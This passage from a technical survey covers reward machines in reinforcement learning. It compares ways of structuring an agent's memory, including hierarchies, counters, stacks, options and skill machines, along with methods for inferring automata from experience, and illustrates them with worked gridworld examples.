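Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, avoid this problem by running several reward machines in parallel and training one network on the environment state and the current state of every machine. The reward is a weighted sum of the machines' rewards. This doesn't require the agent to complete every part of the task, because the agent can earn reward from one machine and ignore another. A designer who wants every part completed has to add a reward that depends on the states of all the machines together.

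One of the paper's experiments shows why separate machines are convenient. A cart balancing a pole had to reach a region on the left, then move to a region on the right and stay there. The first machine gave a reward of 1 per step at the start, 2 after the cart reached the left region and 10 in the right region. Some agents stayed on the left, collecting 2 per step. The designers then added a second machine that ended the episode if the cart stayed on the left half of the track for 300 steps in a row. All ten training runs with the second machine reached a total reward of about 3,000, while some of the ten runs without it stalled at around 800.

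This experiment provides little evidence about large automata, since a single combined machine would also have been small. The vector also doesn't contain the whole memory, because a separate program that monitors the STL formulas tracks how long the cart has been on the left. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues don't compare a vector of machines with one combined machine, so they don't measure how many samples the split saves.

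### Machines that call other machines

Some automata are large because the task repeats the same parts. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2022) lets one reward machine call another, as a program calls a subroutine. The paper's main test environment is CraftWorld, a grid where the agent collects materials and makes things from them. The machine for making a book calls one machine for paper and one for leather, in either order, and then waits for a final event. A stack records where to resume when a called machine finishes. No machine may call itself, directly or through other machines, so the stack has a fixed maximum height.

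Replacing each call with a fresh copy of the called machine turns any such hierarchy into an equivalent flat machine. The copies must stay separate because what happens after "paper" depends on which machine called it. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that the number of states in the flat machine can grow exponentially with the height of the hierarchy (the largest number of nested calls).

For example, suppose the lowest machine waits for A and then B, and each higher machine calls the one below it twice in a row. Every machine has three states, so ten levels have 30 states. Together they encode a sequence of 1,024 events, which would take 1,025 states in a flat machine.

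However, the hierarchy doesn't reduce the number of situations the agent can be in. The current machine state and the stack also have 1,025 possible combinations, so a table with a row for each would be as large as the flat machine's.

The saving comes from reusing policies. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues train options, which are policies for subtasks, each with a rule for when to stop. A formula option controls the agent's moves until a particular event occurs. A call option chooses which machine to call or which event to pursue next. In the ten-level example, the two formula options "reach A" and "reach B" are enough for all 1,024 events. All formula options learn from the same stored experience, so a step taken while pursuing A also improves the policy for reaching B.

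Training several levels at once can be unstable, because a higher level may choose an option that hasn't yet learned to achieve its goal. The method therefore trains call options only when the chosen option achieved its goal. As a result, an option that often ends in a fatal accident can look as good as a safe one that takes the same number of steps.

The experiments compared handwritten hierarchies with the smallest equivalent flat machines on a 13 × 13 grid with four rooms and a lava cell in each. On the two hardest tasks shown, agents with the hierarchy learned faster than agents that used the flat machine with either options or CRM. On a simpler task, fetching a bucket of milk, all three kinds of agent learned at about the same speed. The hierarchy also helped less on small grids and on grids without lava, where the agent could reach the goal whichever options it chose.

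Skills from simpler tasks also made exploration easier. On the large grid with lava, an agent choosing random moves needed 128 times as many episodes to collect its first successful examples of the milk task as an agent choosing randomly among options it had already learned. On a smaller grid with lava, it needed 53 times as many.

### Counters

A machine can also store a count as a number instead of using a separate state for each value. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to a reward machine. A transition can depend on whether a counter is zero, and it can add or subtract a constant from a counter. In the paper's running example, the agent has to visit A until its label changes to B, then visit B, and then visit C exactly as many times as it visited A. The machine needs two non-terminal states and one counter, which goes up at every A and down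 at every C.

The machine stays the same size however many visits the task requires, but the product grows because each of its states combines an environment state, a machine state and a value for every counter. If episodes last at most 100 steps and a counter rises by at most one per step, the counter can take about 100 values. Two such counters have about 10,000 combinations.

Counterfactual Q-learning extends CRM to every combination of machine state and counter values. With three machine states and two counters, it could make 30,000 updates after each real step, so Bester and colleagues suggest limiting these updates to counter values the agent has already encountered. Like CRM, it converges to an optimal policy in the limit.

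Machines with two or more counters can in principle carry out any computation, so they can express rewards that no finite automaton can. But Bester and colleagues focus on episodes of bounded length. With finitely many labels, there are finitely many possible label sequences in these episodes, so a large enough finite automaton can express the same rewards. In this setting, counters make the task easier to write down but don't extend what the agent can learn.

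In a test over 40 trials where the number of visits varied, counterfactual Q-learning needed fewer samples than methods based on ordinary reward machines. This comparison favours the counters, because the other methods trained a separate machine and policy for each number of visits. A single reward machine that counts up to a cap would give the same product as a counter with that cap, and CRM could then make the same updates. On a task without counting, the two methods performed about equally well.

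### Stacks

Counters record how often something happened but are awkward for recording order. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to reward machines, a list in which the machine can read and remove only the most recent entry. In one task, the agent has to find a treasure in a maze and return along the same path. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way out, then removes the latest entry whenever the agent makes the opposite move on the way back.

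Four machine states and four directions are enough to describe this task for a path of any length, but the number of possible stacks grows exponentially with the length of the path. There are about 1.4 million stacks with up to ten moves, and a policy that depends on the whole stack needs a separate row for each.

Varricchione and colleagues therefore also train policies that receive only the top k stack entries. With k = 1, this input has five possible values, one for each direction and one for an empty stack. The top entry is all the agent needs in the maze, because it determines the next move on the way back, and the best route to the treasure on the way out doesn't depend on earlier moves.

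Their test for whether such a policy can be optimal compares all stacks with the same top k entries, for the same environment and machine state. If these stacks always have the same value and the same best actions, the policy can ignore the rest of the stack and still be optimal. This condition is stricter than necessary, since it is enough for one action to be optimal for all of these stacks. Even the maze fails the test, because with discounting, a stack of ten moves is worth less than a stack of two, as the reward is further away. Checking either condition by value iteration also requires solving the full product first, up to some maximum stack height.

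Replacing the stack with counters doesn't help. Varricchione and colleagues consider the task of producing a string of zeros and ones, then a marker, then the same string in reverse. By the Myhill–Nerode test, every string needs its own memory value, so the number of counter combinations any counter machine needs grows at least as fast as 2^n, where n is the episode length.

In the experiments, agents that used only the top entry of the stack learned to solve mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells. Agents with the full stack succeeded only on the smallest, as did ordinary Q-learning with counters. Counterfactual Q-learning with counters never succeeded. Computing time partly explains the results with counters. The counter machine represented the path as one large number and could add only a constant at each transition, so updating that number took exponentially many operations, and a time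 limit may have ended the episodes early.

In a delivery task on a 20 × 20 grid, the stack held the types of shop that the agent still had to visit, and some types had several locations. The top entry isn't always enough, because the best shop to visit next can depend on the shop after it. Among agents that used options, those that received the top two entries learned the eight-delivery task faster than those that received only one. With plain Q-learning, the top entry alone worked better, because the larger Q-table for two entries took too long to fill. So a policy that can't be optimal may still do better after limited training.

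### One policy for each subgoal

Toro Icarte and colleagues train one option for each edge of a reward machine. The machine for delivering coffee and mail has five edges between different states and four self-loops, so the agent learns nine options. Each option learns to trigger its transition as soon as possible. A high-level policy chooses among them and learns from the machine's actual reward. *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) describes this policy as storing a value for each combination of environment state, machine state and next machine state. The agent trains all the options at once on synthetic experience, generated as in CRM.

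An option's policy depends only on the environment state, so each option is small, but there can be many of them. The machine for the ten-site tour has 5,120 edges between different states. One option per edge, with 400 state-action pairs each, gives about two million pairs, five times as many as in the product. Most of these options are duplicates, since "go to A" is the same skill whichever other sites the agent has visited. Sharing one option per event, as Furelos-Blanco and colleagues do, reduces the number of options to ten, with 4,000 state-action pairs in total.

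DiRL, which Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues introduced in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (2021), trains policies in an order that depends on how well the earlier ones work. It turns the task into a graph whose nodes are regions of the environment and whose edges are subtasks, such as reaching the next region without hitting an obstacle. It then searches outwards from the start, as Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm does. At each node it reaches, DiRL trains a policy for each outgoing edge and estimates how often the policy succeeds. The length of an edge is the negative logarithm of this success rate, so the shortest path is the one with the highest product of success rates. For example, DiRL prefers a path of three subtasks that each succeed 90% of the time (73% overall) to a path of two that each succeed 80% of the time (64% overall).

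DiRL addresses problems from earlier sections in two ways. It measures how hard each edge is in the environment, so in the parcel example it would choose the stairs once it found that the lift never reaches the office. It also trains each policy from the states where the preceding policies actually finish, so the agent can practise a late subgoal directly instead of having to reach it by accident.

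### Skills that combine without further training

A policy for "reach a button" may cross a blue region, so it can't be relied on for the task "reach a button without entering a blue region". With options, the agent would have to learn a new policy for that task. In *Skill Machines*, Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) train skills that the agent can combine to handle such conditions.

Each skill primitive belongs to one event or constraint. For each action, it stores a value for every possible outcome rather than a single value. An outcome is the set of events that hold when the agent stops and the constraints it broke on the way. The agent can then combine primitives with simple arithmetic. The value of "A or B" is the larger of the two values, the value of "A and B" is the smaller, and "not A" reverses the scale between the best and worst possible values. With three events, the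 agent can pursue any of 2^(2^3) = 256 logical conditions without learning a policy for each.

The number of outcomes can grow exponentially. With ten events and one constraint, there are 2^11 = 2,048 possible sets. Most of them never occur in a grid where each cell has at most one event, and the algorithm updates values only for outcomes the agent has encountered.

For a new task, the method first runs value iteration on the reward machine alone. In each machine state, it picks the transition with the highest value as the next subgoal and marks transitions with zero value as ones to avoid. It then combines the primitives into a skill that reaches the subgoal while avoiding those transitions. The result is a skill machine, which assigns one skill to each state of the reward machine.

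Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that this policy always completes the task if the agent can achieve every transition's condition from every environment state. The broken lift in the parcel example violates this assumption, so a skill machine would choose the lift and never reach the office.

The paper also assumes a deterministic environment, so that maximising discounted reward also maximises the chance of completing the task. With random moves, these two goals can conflict, as in the example from Voloshin and colleagues, because discounting can favour a quick route that sometimes fails over a slow one that always succeeds. In a deterministic environment, a fixed route either succeeds or fails, so the route with the highest discounted reward succeeds if any route does.

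In the office grid, the agent trained 11 primitives for 100,000 steps in total and reused them in four experiments. The comparison methods trained for 400,000 steps in each experiment. The longest task was to deliver mail until none was left, then deliver coffee while people were in the office, and finally patrol four rooms. Q-learning and CRM failed to learn this task, while options and skill machines succeeded. Across 60 runs, skill machines were close to optimal from the start. The paper reports average rewards instead of success rates.

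A second environment used images as input, so the primitives were neural networks and only approximately correct. Average rewards were again close to optimal, but small errors sometimes added up to a failure on the two tasks with the hardest constraints. One of these tasks was to keep collecting objects that were blue or square, but not both.

### When the nearest coffee machine is the wrong one

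Solving each subgoal as quickly as possible doesn't always solve the whole task quickly. Suppose an agent on the top row of the 10 × 10 grid has to fetch coffee and take it to the office. It starts in column 4, the office is in column 10, and there are coffee machines in columns 1 and 8. Moves never slip, the discount factor is 0.9, and delivery earns a reward of 1.

| Coffee machine | Moves to coffee | Moves from there to the office | Total moves | Discounted reward |
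|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column 1 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 0.31 |
| Column 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0.59 |

An option that learns to reach coffee as soon as possible goes to column 1, which takes one fewer move on the first subgoal but seven more on the second. The high-level policy can't correct this, because both coffee machines trigger the same transition and the agent has only one option for it. A skill machine has the same problem. Nothing in DiRL favors column 8, since a policy that reaches either coffee machine succeeds at the first subtask. Such policies are called recursively optimal, meaning each is the best for its own subtask.

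Solving subgoals separately can make the whole task impossible as well as slower. If a one-way door closed behind the agent at column 1, taking the fastest route to the coffee would prevent delivery. The assumption that every condition is achievable from every state rules out this failure. On the open grid, no trip takes more than 18 moves, so an agent that solves n subgoals separately always finishes within 18n moves, though it may take much longer than necessary.

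The first policy would choose correctly if it received a finishing bonus equal to the value of starting the second subgoal from where it finished. That value is 0.43 in column 1 and 0.9 in column 8. Discounting these by the moves needed to reach each column gives 0.31 and 0.59, the correct values for the whole task. But these bonuses are the values of product states, which the decomposition was supposed to avoid.

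The agent needs these values only for states in which a subgoal can end, which in the example means two cells instead of 100. The designer could also give the coffee machines different labels, so that the agent learns an option for each one and the high-level policy can choose between them.

In the ten-site tour, each site is a single cell, so ten options are enough to reach every place where a subgoal can end. The high-level policy makes decisions only at the start and on arrival at a new site. This gives 5,111 combinations of position and visited set before the tour is complete, compared with 102,300 in the product. The number still grows exponentially with the number of sites. If moves never slip, the decomposition still allows an optimal policy. If they can slip, the agent may land next to a different site and do better by switching targets, but it can't switch until the current option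 ends.

| Method | Can the policy be optimal for the whole task? |
|---|---|
| Table over all joint states of small automata | yes |
| Counters, or a policy that receives the full stack | yes |
| Top k entries of the stack | if one action is best for all stacks that share those entries |
| Options, hierarchies and DiRL | if each subtask can end in only one state, moves are deterministic and the high-level choice is optimal |
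| Skill machine without further training | not in general, but it completes the task under the assumptions above |
| Skill machine followed by Q-learning | yes |

For the tabular methods marked "yes", Q-learning finds an optimal policy in the limit if the agent keeps trying every action.

The last method in the table uses the combined skills as a starting point. While Q-learning learns values for the specific task, the agent chooses actions by the larger of two numbers, the learned value times γ and the skill's value times (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the agent uses the learned value once it exceeds one ninth of the skill's value. In the office grid, this combination gave the best results wherever the skill machine alone wasn't already optimal. But Q-learning again needs a table over the full product, and in the coffee example the agent would start with the 12-move route and have to find the 6-move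 route through random exploration.

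## Learning the automaton or a memory from experience

The sample counts so far assume that the agent has the automaton or at least observes its state. An agent with neither has to build a memory from its own episodes. It can infer an automaton from the labels and rewards it has seen, or train a network to store whatever helps it earn reward.

### Fitting an automaton to recorded episodes

Suppose the agent has recorded 1,000 episodes of 50 labels each, along with the rewards. It is easy to construct a reward machine that reproduces this record by using one state for each distinct prefix of an episode. But that machine can need up to about 50,000 states, and it can't predict rewards once a new episode diverges from all the recorded ones, because it has no transition for the new sequence.

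A smaller automaton treats some histories as equivalent, so it also predicts rewards for new sequences. Finding the smallest one that fits the record is hard because merging two states forces their successors to merge as well, and a merger that fits the record may rule out a better one elsewhere. E. Mark Gold proved in *Complexity of Automaton Identification from Given Data* (1978) that the problem is NP-hard. Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth showed in 1993 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a consistent automaton whose size is at most some fixed power of the smallest possible size. Minimising a known automaton is easy by comparison because it already specifies the reward for every sequence, while a learner with only a record has to choose the rewards for most sequences.

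Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent's own mistakes supply the record. Their algorithm, JIRP, repeats four steps:

1. The agent runs an episode of Q-learning with counterfactual updates, using its current guess at the reward machine.
2. It compares the rewards it received with those the guess predicts.
3. If they differ, it stores the episode's labels and rewards as a counterexample.
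4. A constraint solver finds the smallest machine that reproduces every counterexample, and this machine becomes the new guess.

For example, suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for visiting A and then B, but only once. JIRP could proceed like this.

| Current guess | What the agent does | Reward at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| One state, no rewards | wanders onto A, then B | 1 |
| One state, reward at every B | goes straight to B | 0 |
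| Two states, reward at every B after the first A | visits A, B and B again | 0 |
| Two states, starting over after each reward | visits A, B, A, B | 0 |
| Three states | visits A, then B | 1 |

Each wrong guess in the middle of the table predicts a reward, and the agent disproves the guess by trying to collect that reward. The last guess has the right number of states, but the solver may still have to correct a few transitions that the agent didn't test in these episodes.

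The solver tries one size at a time, starting with a single state. For each size k, a program writes a logical formula that has a solution exactly when some machine with k states fits all the counterexamples. The formula needs a variable for every combination of a state, a label and a next state. For the tour of ten sites in any order, the final size is 1,024 states, which requires more than 10 million of these variables, plus others to track the machine's state in each recorded episode. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the exact method doesn't scale to large problems, and they also use a faster heuristic. However, the heuristic may return a machine larger than necessary, and their convergence proof requires the smallest one.

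The proof also requires episodes that grow exponentially with the number of environment states, to more than 10^30 steps for the 100-cell grid. Much shorter episodes should be enough. If the true machine and the current guess run side by side in the environment, the combined process has at most |S||Q|² states, because the guess never has more states than the true machine. The shortest route to a disagreement never repeats a combined state, so it takes at most |S||Q|² steps, or 1,600 for "A, then B, then C". An agent that explores at random has some chance, possibly tiny, of following that route in each episode.

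In a driving task with right-of-way rules, JIRP found an optimal policy within 100,000 steps. Two alternatives, Q-learning with an enlarged state and a deep hierarchical method, still obtained almost no reward after as many as two million steps. In an office task and a Minecraft-like task, the alternatives had reached only 60% of the optimal reward by the time JIRP converged.

### Learning by asking questions

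Gold's result applies to a learner that must use the data it is given. The problem is easier if the learner can choose its own data. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) relies on a teacher who answers two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks which rewards a given sequence of labels earns. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a machine, and the teacher either confirms that it is correct or gives a sequence on which it fails.

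L* records the answers in a table. The rows are label sequences, the columns are continuations, and each entry is the reward at the end of the continuation. This is the final table for the one-time task "A, then B".

| Labels so far | then A | then B | then A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

L* starts with only the first two columns. In those columns, the rows "none" and "A" differ, so they need separate states, but "A, B" looks the same as "none". L* therefore proposes a two-state machine that starts over after each reward. The teacher replies with the counterexample A, B, A, B, and L* adds the third column, which separates "A, B" from "none". Adding one more label to any of these rows now gives a row already in the table, so the table describes a complete machine. L* is thus applying the Myhill–Nerode test with a small set of continuations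 instead of all of them.

Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, cite a bound on the number of queries of order

k² + k m |Q|²,

where k is the number of labels and m is the length of the longest counterexample. For three sites in a fixed order and counterexamples of up to six labels, this comes to about 300. For ten sites in any order and counterexamples of ten labels, it is about 105 million. L* is polynomial in the size of the automaton, but that size is exponential in the number of sites. Even a table with no wasted queries would need over 10,000 rows to cover each of the 1,024 visited sets followed by each of the ten sites.

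A reinforcement learner has no teacher, so it can only approximate both kinds of query. To find out what the sequence A, B, A, B earns, the agent has to produce it, and it may slip onto C along the way. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, the agent needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of an answer. Locked doors or one-way passages can make some sequences impossible. Equivalence queries are harder, because no number of matching results proves that a guessed machine is right unless the agent knows a limit on the true machine's number of states. Even then, the number of tests can grow exponentially with how many more states the true machine might have than the guess.

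Rens and colleagues work around this for an agent that knows the environment's transition probabilities but not the reward, and that can reset the environment at any time for a small penalty. For each membership query, a planner computes the policy that produces the required labels in the fewest expected steps, including resets after a wrong label. Once the table is complete, the agent builds the machine, solves the product, and compares the predicted average reward with a value that a human expert considers achievable. If the prediction is lower, the machine must be wrong, and the agent acts at random until it finds a counterexample. If the prediction is high enough, the agent follows the policy until a reward contradicts the machine.

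Rens and colleagues prove that the agent eventually achieves the expert's value if that value is achievable. The agent may then stop improving, because a wrong machine can predict enough reward to reach that value and never produce a contradiction. If the expert's value is not achievable, the agent keeps searching for counterexamples forever.

The experiments used three small gridworlds in which moves failed 5% of the time. The agent asked an average of 835 membership queries in a treasure hunt, 6,060 in an office task and 850 in a third problem. It also found 509, 152 and 248 counterexamples, respectively. These counts are surprisingly high, because L* should need at most one counterexample per state of the true machine, and the machines had few states. The agent earned more reward than a deep Q-network, but the comparison favored the agent. The network received a count of past events but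 not their order, on which rewards depended, and it didn't know the transition probabilities.

In the office task, L* also found a smaller machine than the one the designers had written, merging two pairs of states that they had unnecessarily kept separate.

### Noisy rewards and noisy labels

JIRP requires every reward to match exactly, so slight noise can make it fail. If the same labels earn 0.95 in one episode and 1.02 in another, no reward machine fits both. If the labels differ in some irrelevant way, a machine can fit the noise by adding states. In the mining task with gold and platinum, *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* found that JIRP inferred larger and larger machines until it ran out of time.

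The paper, which first appeared in a shorter version in 2022, gives each transition an average reward and accepts any observed reward within a known distance of it. When the method encounters a counterexample, it first tries to fit it by shifting these averages, and calls the solver for a new structure only if that fails. Suppose gold gives an average reward of 1, platinum gives 1.1, and the noise is at most 0.1 either way. A machine that doesn't distinguish them may fit the early observations, but no single average is within 0.1 of both a reward of 0.92 and one of 1.18.

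Averaging repeated episodes is simpler, but the agent has to reproduce the same trajectory many times. With 20 repetitions per counterexample, this baseline learned the mining task more slowly. In a farming task where trajectories rarely recur, it got stuck trying to collect five repetitions. When the rewards had no noise, all three methods did equally well.

Errors in the labels cause more trouble, because they change the automaton's state. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) points out that JIRP assumes the agent reads every label correctly, and extends it to uncertain labels. Even a good sensor can often be wrong when it reports a rare event. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time, on a grid where two of 108 cells contain coffee. When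 the sensor fires, the probability that the agent has found coffee is only 65%.

Prob-IRM keeps a probability for each machine state instead of a single current state. After each episode, it generates ten possible label sequences from the sensor readings. A logic-based learner then looks for a simple machine that explains most of the likely sequences, and it may ignore unlikely ones. The agent learns a new machine when the current one often assigns a low probability to the way episodes end. This requires the agent to know for certain whether each episode ended in success or failure.

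Prob-IRM usually matched the final performance of an agent with a correct handwritten machine, but took longer to reach it. It solved the task "A, then B, then C, then D" when detections were correct 90% of the time. At 80%, its average fell because of one difficult set of maps. A method that ignored sensor errors solved the office tasks with perfect labels but did much worse with noisy ones. It also failed a four-colour sequence in a continuous environment, even without noise, because the solver received too many conflicting episodes at once and timed out.

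At 80% detection accuracy, Prob-IRM handled sequences of up to three sites, but did worse with four and much worse with five. Five correct detections in a row occur only about a third of the time, and false alarms leave even fewer error-free examples.

A machine that is correct for perfect labels can be a poor memory for noisy ones. When all the sensors were noisy, the learned machine did better than the handwritten one. The handwritten machine let the agent finish the coffee task in a single step if it detected coffee and the office at the same time. False alarms gradually added probability to this shortcut and ended episodes early. The learned machine built up that probability more slowly.

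### Inferring the labels as well

Shehab and colleagues infer both the labels and the machine without observing any rewards. Their method instead requires an expert's action probabilities after every history. If the expert acts differently in the same cell after two histories, those histories must lead to different machine states. A solver searches for a labelling of the cells and a machine that satisfy all these constraints. If two histories never lead to different expert behaviour, the constraints don't separate them, so the method recovers only the memory that the expert's policy uses.

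Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length |S||Q|² contain all the information the solver can use. In one experiment, an expert patrolled four rooms in order on a 4 × 4 grid, so |S||Q|² was 256. Histories of length nine were enough in practice, but there were already 382,000 of them, and they produced 414 million pairs that the solver had to keep apart. Storing these pairs took about 25 GB.

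An active version starts with short histories and collects machines that fit them. It then looks for pairs of longer histories on which the candidates disagree, preferring pairs that half of the candidates would separate, because asking about such a pair can eliminate half of them. In the patrol task, the active version used 10,300 histories and 292,000 pairs, and cut the average computing time from about two hours to one. The larger of two configurations found the correct machine in 29 of 30 trials, while randomly chosen questions left an average of 378 candidates.

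The method identifies which cells share a label, but not which label it is. For the patrol task, it finds 36 solutions that differ only in the numbering of the labels and states.

### When the dynamics also depend on history

So far, the environment itself has been Markovian. In a regular decision process, which Ronen Brafman and Giuseppe De Giacomo introduced in 2019, a hidden automaton affects both the reward and the next observation. For example, a door may open only if the agent rang a bell earlier, even though the agent's current observation doesn't show whether the bell was rung. The agent can't pool its experience of the door across automaton states, because the door behaves differently in each.

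*Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (Ronca and De Giacomo, 2021) shows that an agent can find a near-optimal policy in time polynomial in parameters that describe the process. Two of these parameters measure how easily the agent can identify the hidden states. One is the degree of determinism, the smallest nonzero probability of any next observation. When it is small, some transition is rare, and the agent may take a long time to discover it.

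The other parameter is the distinguishability μ. If two histories lead to states with different futures and the agent then acts uniformly at random, at least one continuation must be more likely after one history than after the other. For every such pair of states, the largest difference in probability is at least μ. If μ is small, the agent needs many samples to tell whether two histories lead to the same state.

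This parameter can be very small even in an easy task. Suppose a sign shows "left" or "right". The agent then presses a left or right button 20 times and earns a reward if the last press matches the sign. The other presses have no effect, and the agent can't observe how many it has made. The hidden automaton needs only about 40 states to record the sign and the number of presses. But the two signs lead to different observations only at the last press, and any particular sequence of 20 random presses has probability 1/2^20, so μ is about one in a million. Each additional press halves it. A learner that compares individual continuations would need about a million episodes to see a given one even once.

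The offline method of Cipollone, Jonsson and colleagues (2023) has the same weakness. It learns an automaton from a fixed set of episodes and then computes a policy. Its PAC bound depends on a version of the distinguishability parameter and on how well the data cover the behaviour of a good policy. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) reports that this parameter decays exponentially with the number of automaton states, and that Deb and colleagues replaced it in 2025 with a measure based on formal languages.

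Such a measure can compare whole sets of continuations. In the button task, the set of continuations in which the last press is left and earns a reward has probability 1/2 after one sign and zero after the other. A few dozen episodes are enough to detect this difference, however many presses come before the last one.

*Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* points out that data alone can't show whether the distinguishability condition holds. If every recorded episode stopped after ten presses, the two signs would look identical, and the data wouldn't show that a later press matters. The paper's method instead uses a given set of candidate models to determine whether the condition holds.

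A better measure can't remove every exponential dependence. Suppose 50 random bits arrive one at a time, followed by a final bit that shows whether a secret subset of the 50 contains an even number of ones, but is wrong 10% of the time. An automaton with about 100 states can track this. A few hundred episodes contain enough information to identify the subset, but nobody knows a polynomial-time way to find it, and there are 2^50 subsets to check. Ronca and De Giacomo use this problem, called noisy parity, to justify including distinguishability in their bound. If noisy parity is as hard as cryptographers assume, no algorithm can have a PAC guarantee that is polynomial in the remaining parameters alone.

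### Windows of recent observations

An agent can also treat its last m observations and actions as the state instead of using an automaton. In *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory*, Efroni, Jin and colleagues (2022) study environments where this window always determines the hidden state. They give algorithms whose sample complexity grows exponentially with m but not with episode length. The sample complexity also doesn't depend on the number of possible observations, which matters when the observations are images.

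A combination lock shows why the exponential growth is unavoidable. Suppose the agent has to enter a secret code of ten moves, with four choices for each, and learns only at the end whether the code was right. There are 4^10 combinations, so the agent needs about 524,000 attempts on average. A window of the last ten moves contains everything that affects the reward, but it doesn't help the agent find the code.

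An automaton state that showed whether the code was right so far would help in the same way as a reward for each subgoal, and the agent could open the lock within 31 attempts. An agent that had the automaton itself could read the code from the transitions. Supplying the automaton gives the agent information about the task that it would otherwise need many samples to discover.

The window has to cover the time between an event and its effect. If the agent picks up coffee 200 steps before it reaches the office, the window has to cover 200 steps, while an automaton needs one state for "has coffee". In the experiments with stochastic reward machines, a deep Q-network that received the last 200 labels did much worse than the agent that inferred a machine. Parac and colleagues shorten the histories by deleting empty labels and immediate repetitions. A window over the remaining events can reach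 much further back, but irrelevant events still push old ones out.

### Recurrent networks, transformers and writable memory

A recurrent network summarises the history in a vector of numbers and updates it after each observation. An automaton is a special case in which the vector can take only |Q| values. The network usually has enough storage, but it has to learn what to store, and its only evidence may be a reward that arrives hundreds of steps after the relevant event. A transformer instead keeps the recent observations and learns which ones to use for the current decision, so it can access an early observation directly as long as that observation is still in its context window.

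A delayed reward can be hard to learn from because the agent forgets an earlier event, or because it fails to connect the reward with the action that made it possible, which is the credit assignment problem. Ni, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, separate the two difficulties with a pair of mazes. Each is a long corridor that ends in a choice between two directions, and a sign at the start shows which one is right. In the passive version, the agent sees the sign automatically and only has to remember it. In the active version, the agent starts one step away and has to go to the sign first, an action that is rewarded only at the far end of the corridor.

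Transformers could solve tasks that required remembering an observation from 1,500 steps earlier, but they didn't improve long-term credit assignment. Similarly, an agent given the state of an automaton that records the sign would no longer have to learn to remember it, but in the active maze the agent would still have to discover that the sign is worth looking at.

Newer architectures extend the memory further. ELMUR, which Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov introduced in 2025, adds memory slots to each layer of a transformer and overwrites the least recently updated slots. It solved a corridor task of this kind with a million steps, 100,000 times the length of its attention window. However, ELMUR was trained to imitate demonstrations, so it didn't have to learn from a delayed reward which actions were useful.

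Another approach, used in *Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999), makes writing to memory one of the agent's actions. With four moves and one bit of memory, the agent has eight actions, because it chooses both a move and a value for the bit. The ten-site tour requires ten bits. If the agent can flip at most one bit per step, it has 44 actions in each of the 102,400 combinations of cell and memory, or about 4.5 million state-action pairs, compared with 409,600 when an automaton updates the memory. The agent must also learn what to write and how to use it at the same time. Recording a visit to A helps only if the agent uses that bit to choose later actions, and using the bit helps only if the agent sets it consistently.

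Parac and colleagues directly compared learned and supplied memory by giving a recurrent policy the same noisy labels as Prob-IRM. The recurrent policy did not reliably solve any of the three office tasks, even with perfect labels, although these tasks need only a few automaton states. In the continuous environment, it learned two of the three tasks, more slowly than the agents with reward machines, and made no progress on the four-colour sequence. Part of the gap may come from reward shaping, which the agents with reward machines used by default. A recurrent policy has no automaton from which to derive shaping rewards.

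### What a wrong memory does

If the memory has too many states but still tracks the task correctly, the agent can learn an optimal policy but needs more samples. If it has too few, it can rule out good behaviour. For example, without a state for "has coffee", a table stores an average over visits to the office with and without coffee, and this average changes whenever the agent changes how often it brings coffee. More samples can't fix this, because no single value is right for both situations.

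Counterfactual updates can spread the errors of a wrong machine. JIRP uses the real reward for the machine's presumed current state, but uses the rewards predicted by its guessed machine for all other states. Suppose the guessed machine rewards every visit to B after the first A. Each time the agent steps onto B, it records an imaginary reward for the state "after A", including situations where the agent has already collected the real one. The agent discovers the error only when it visits B a second time after A. Xu and colleagues limit the damage by discarding value estimates when the guess changes, except where states of the old and new machines are equivalent.

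A designer can read an inferred machine and correct a wrong transition, provided the labels mean something. The hidden vector of a recurrent network has no such list of states and transitions. But an inferred machine can also contain an error that can't be detected from its diagram or the agent's experience. Suppose visiting C after A and then B earned an extra reward of 10, but the agent had never done so. The three-state machine for "A, then B" would agree with every episode so far. The agent would have no reason to visit C after B, so it could discover that the machine was incomplete only through random exploration.
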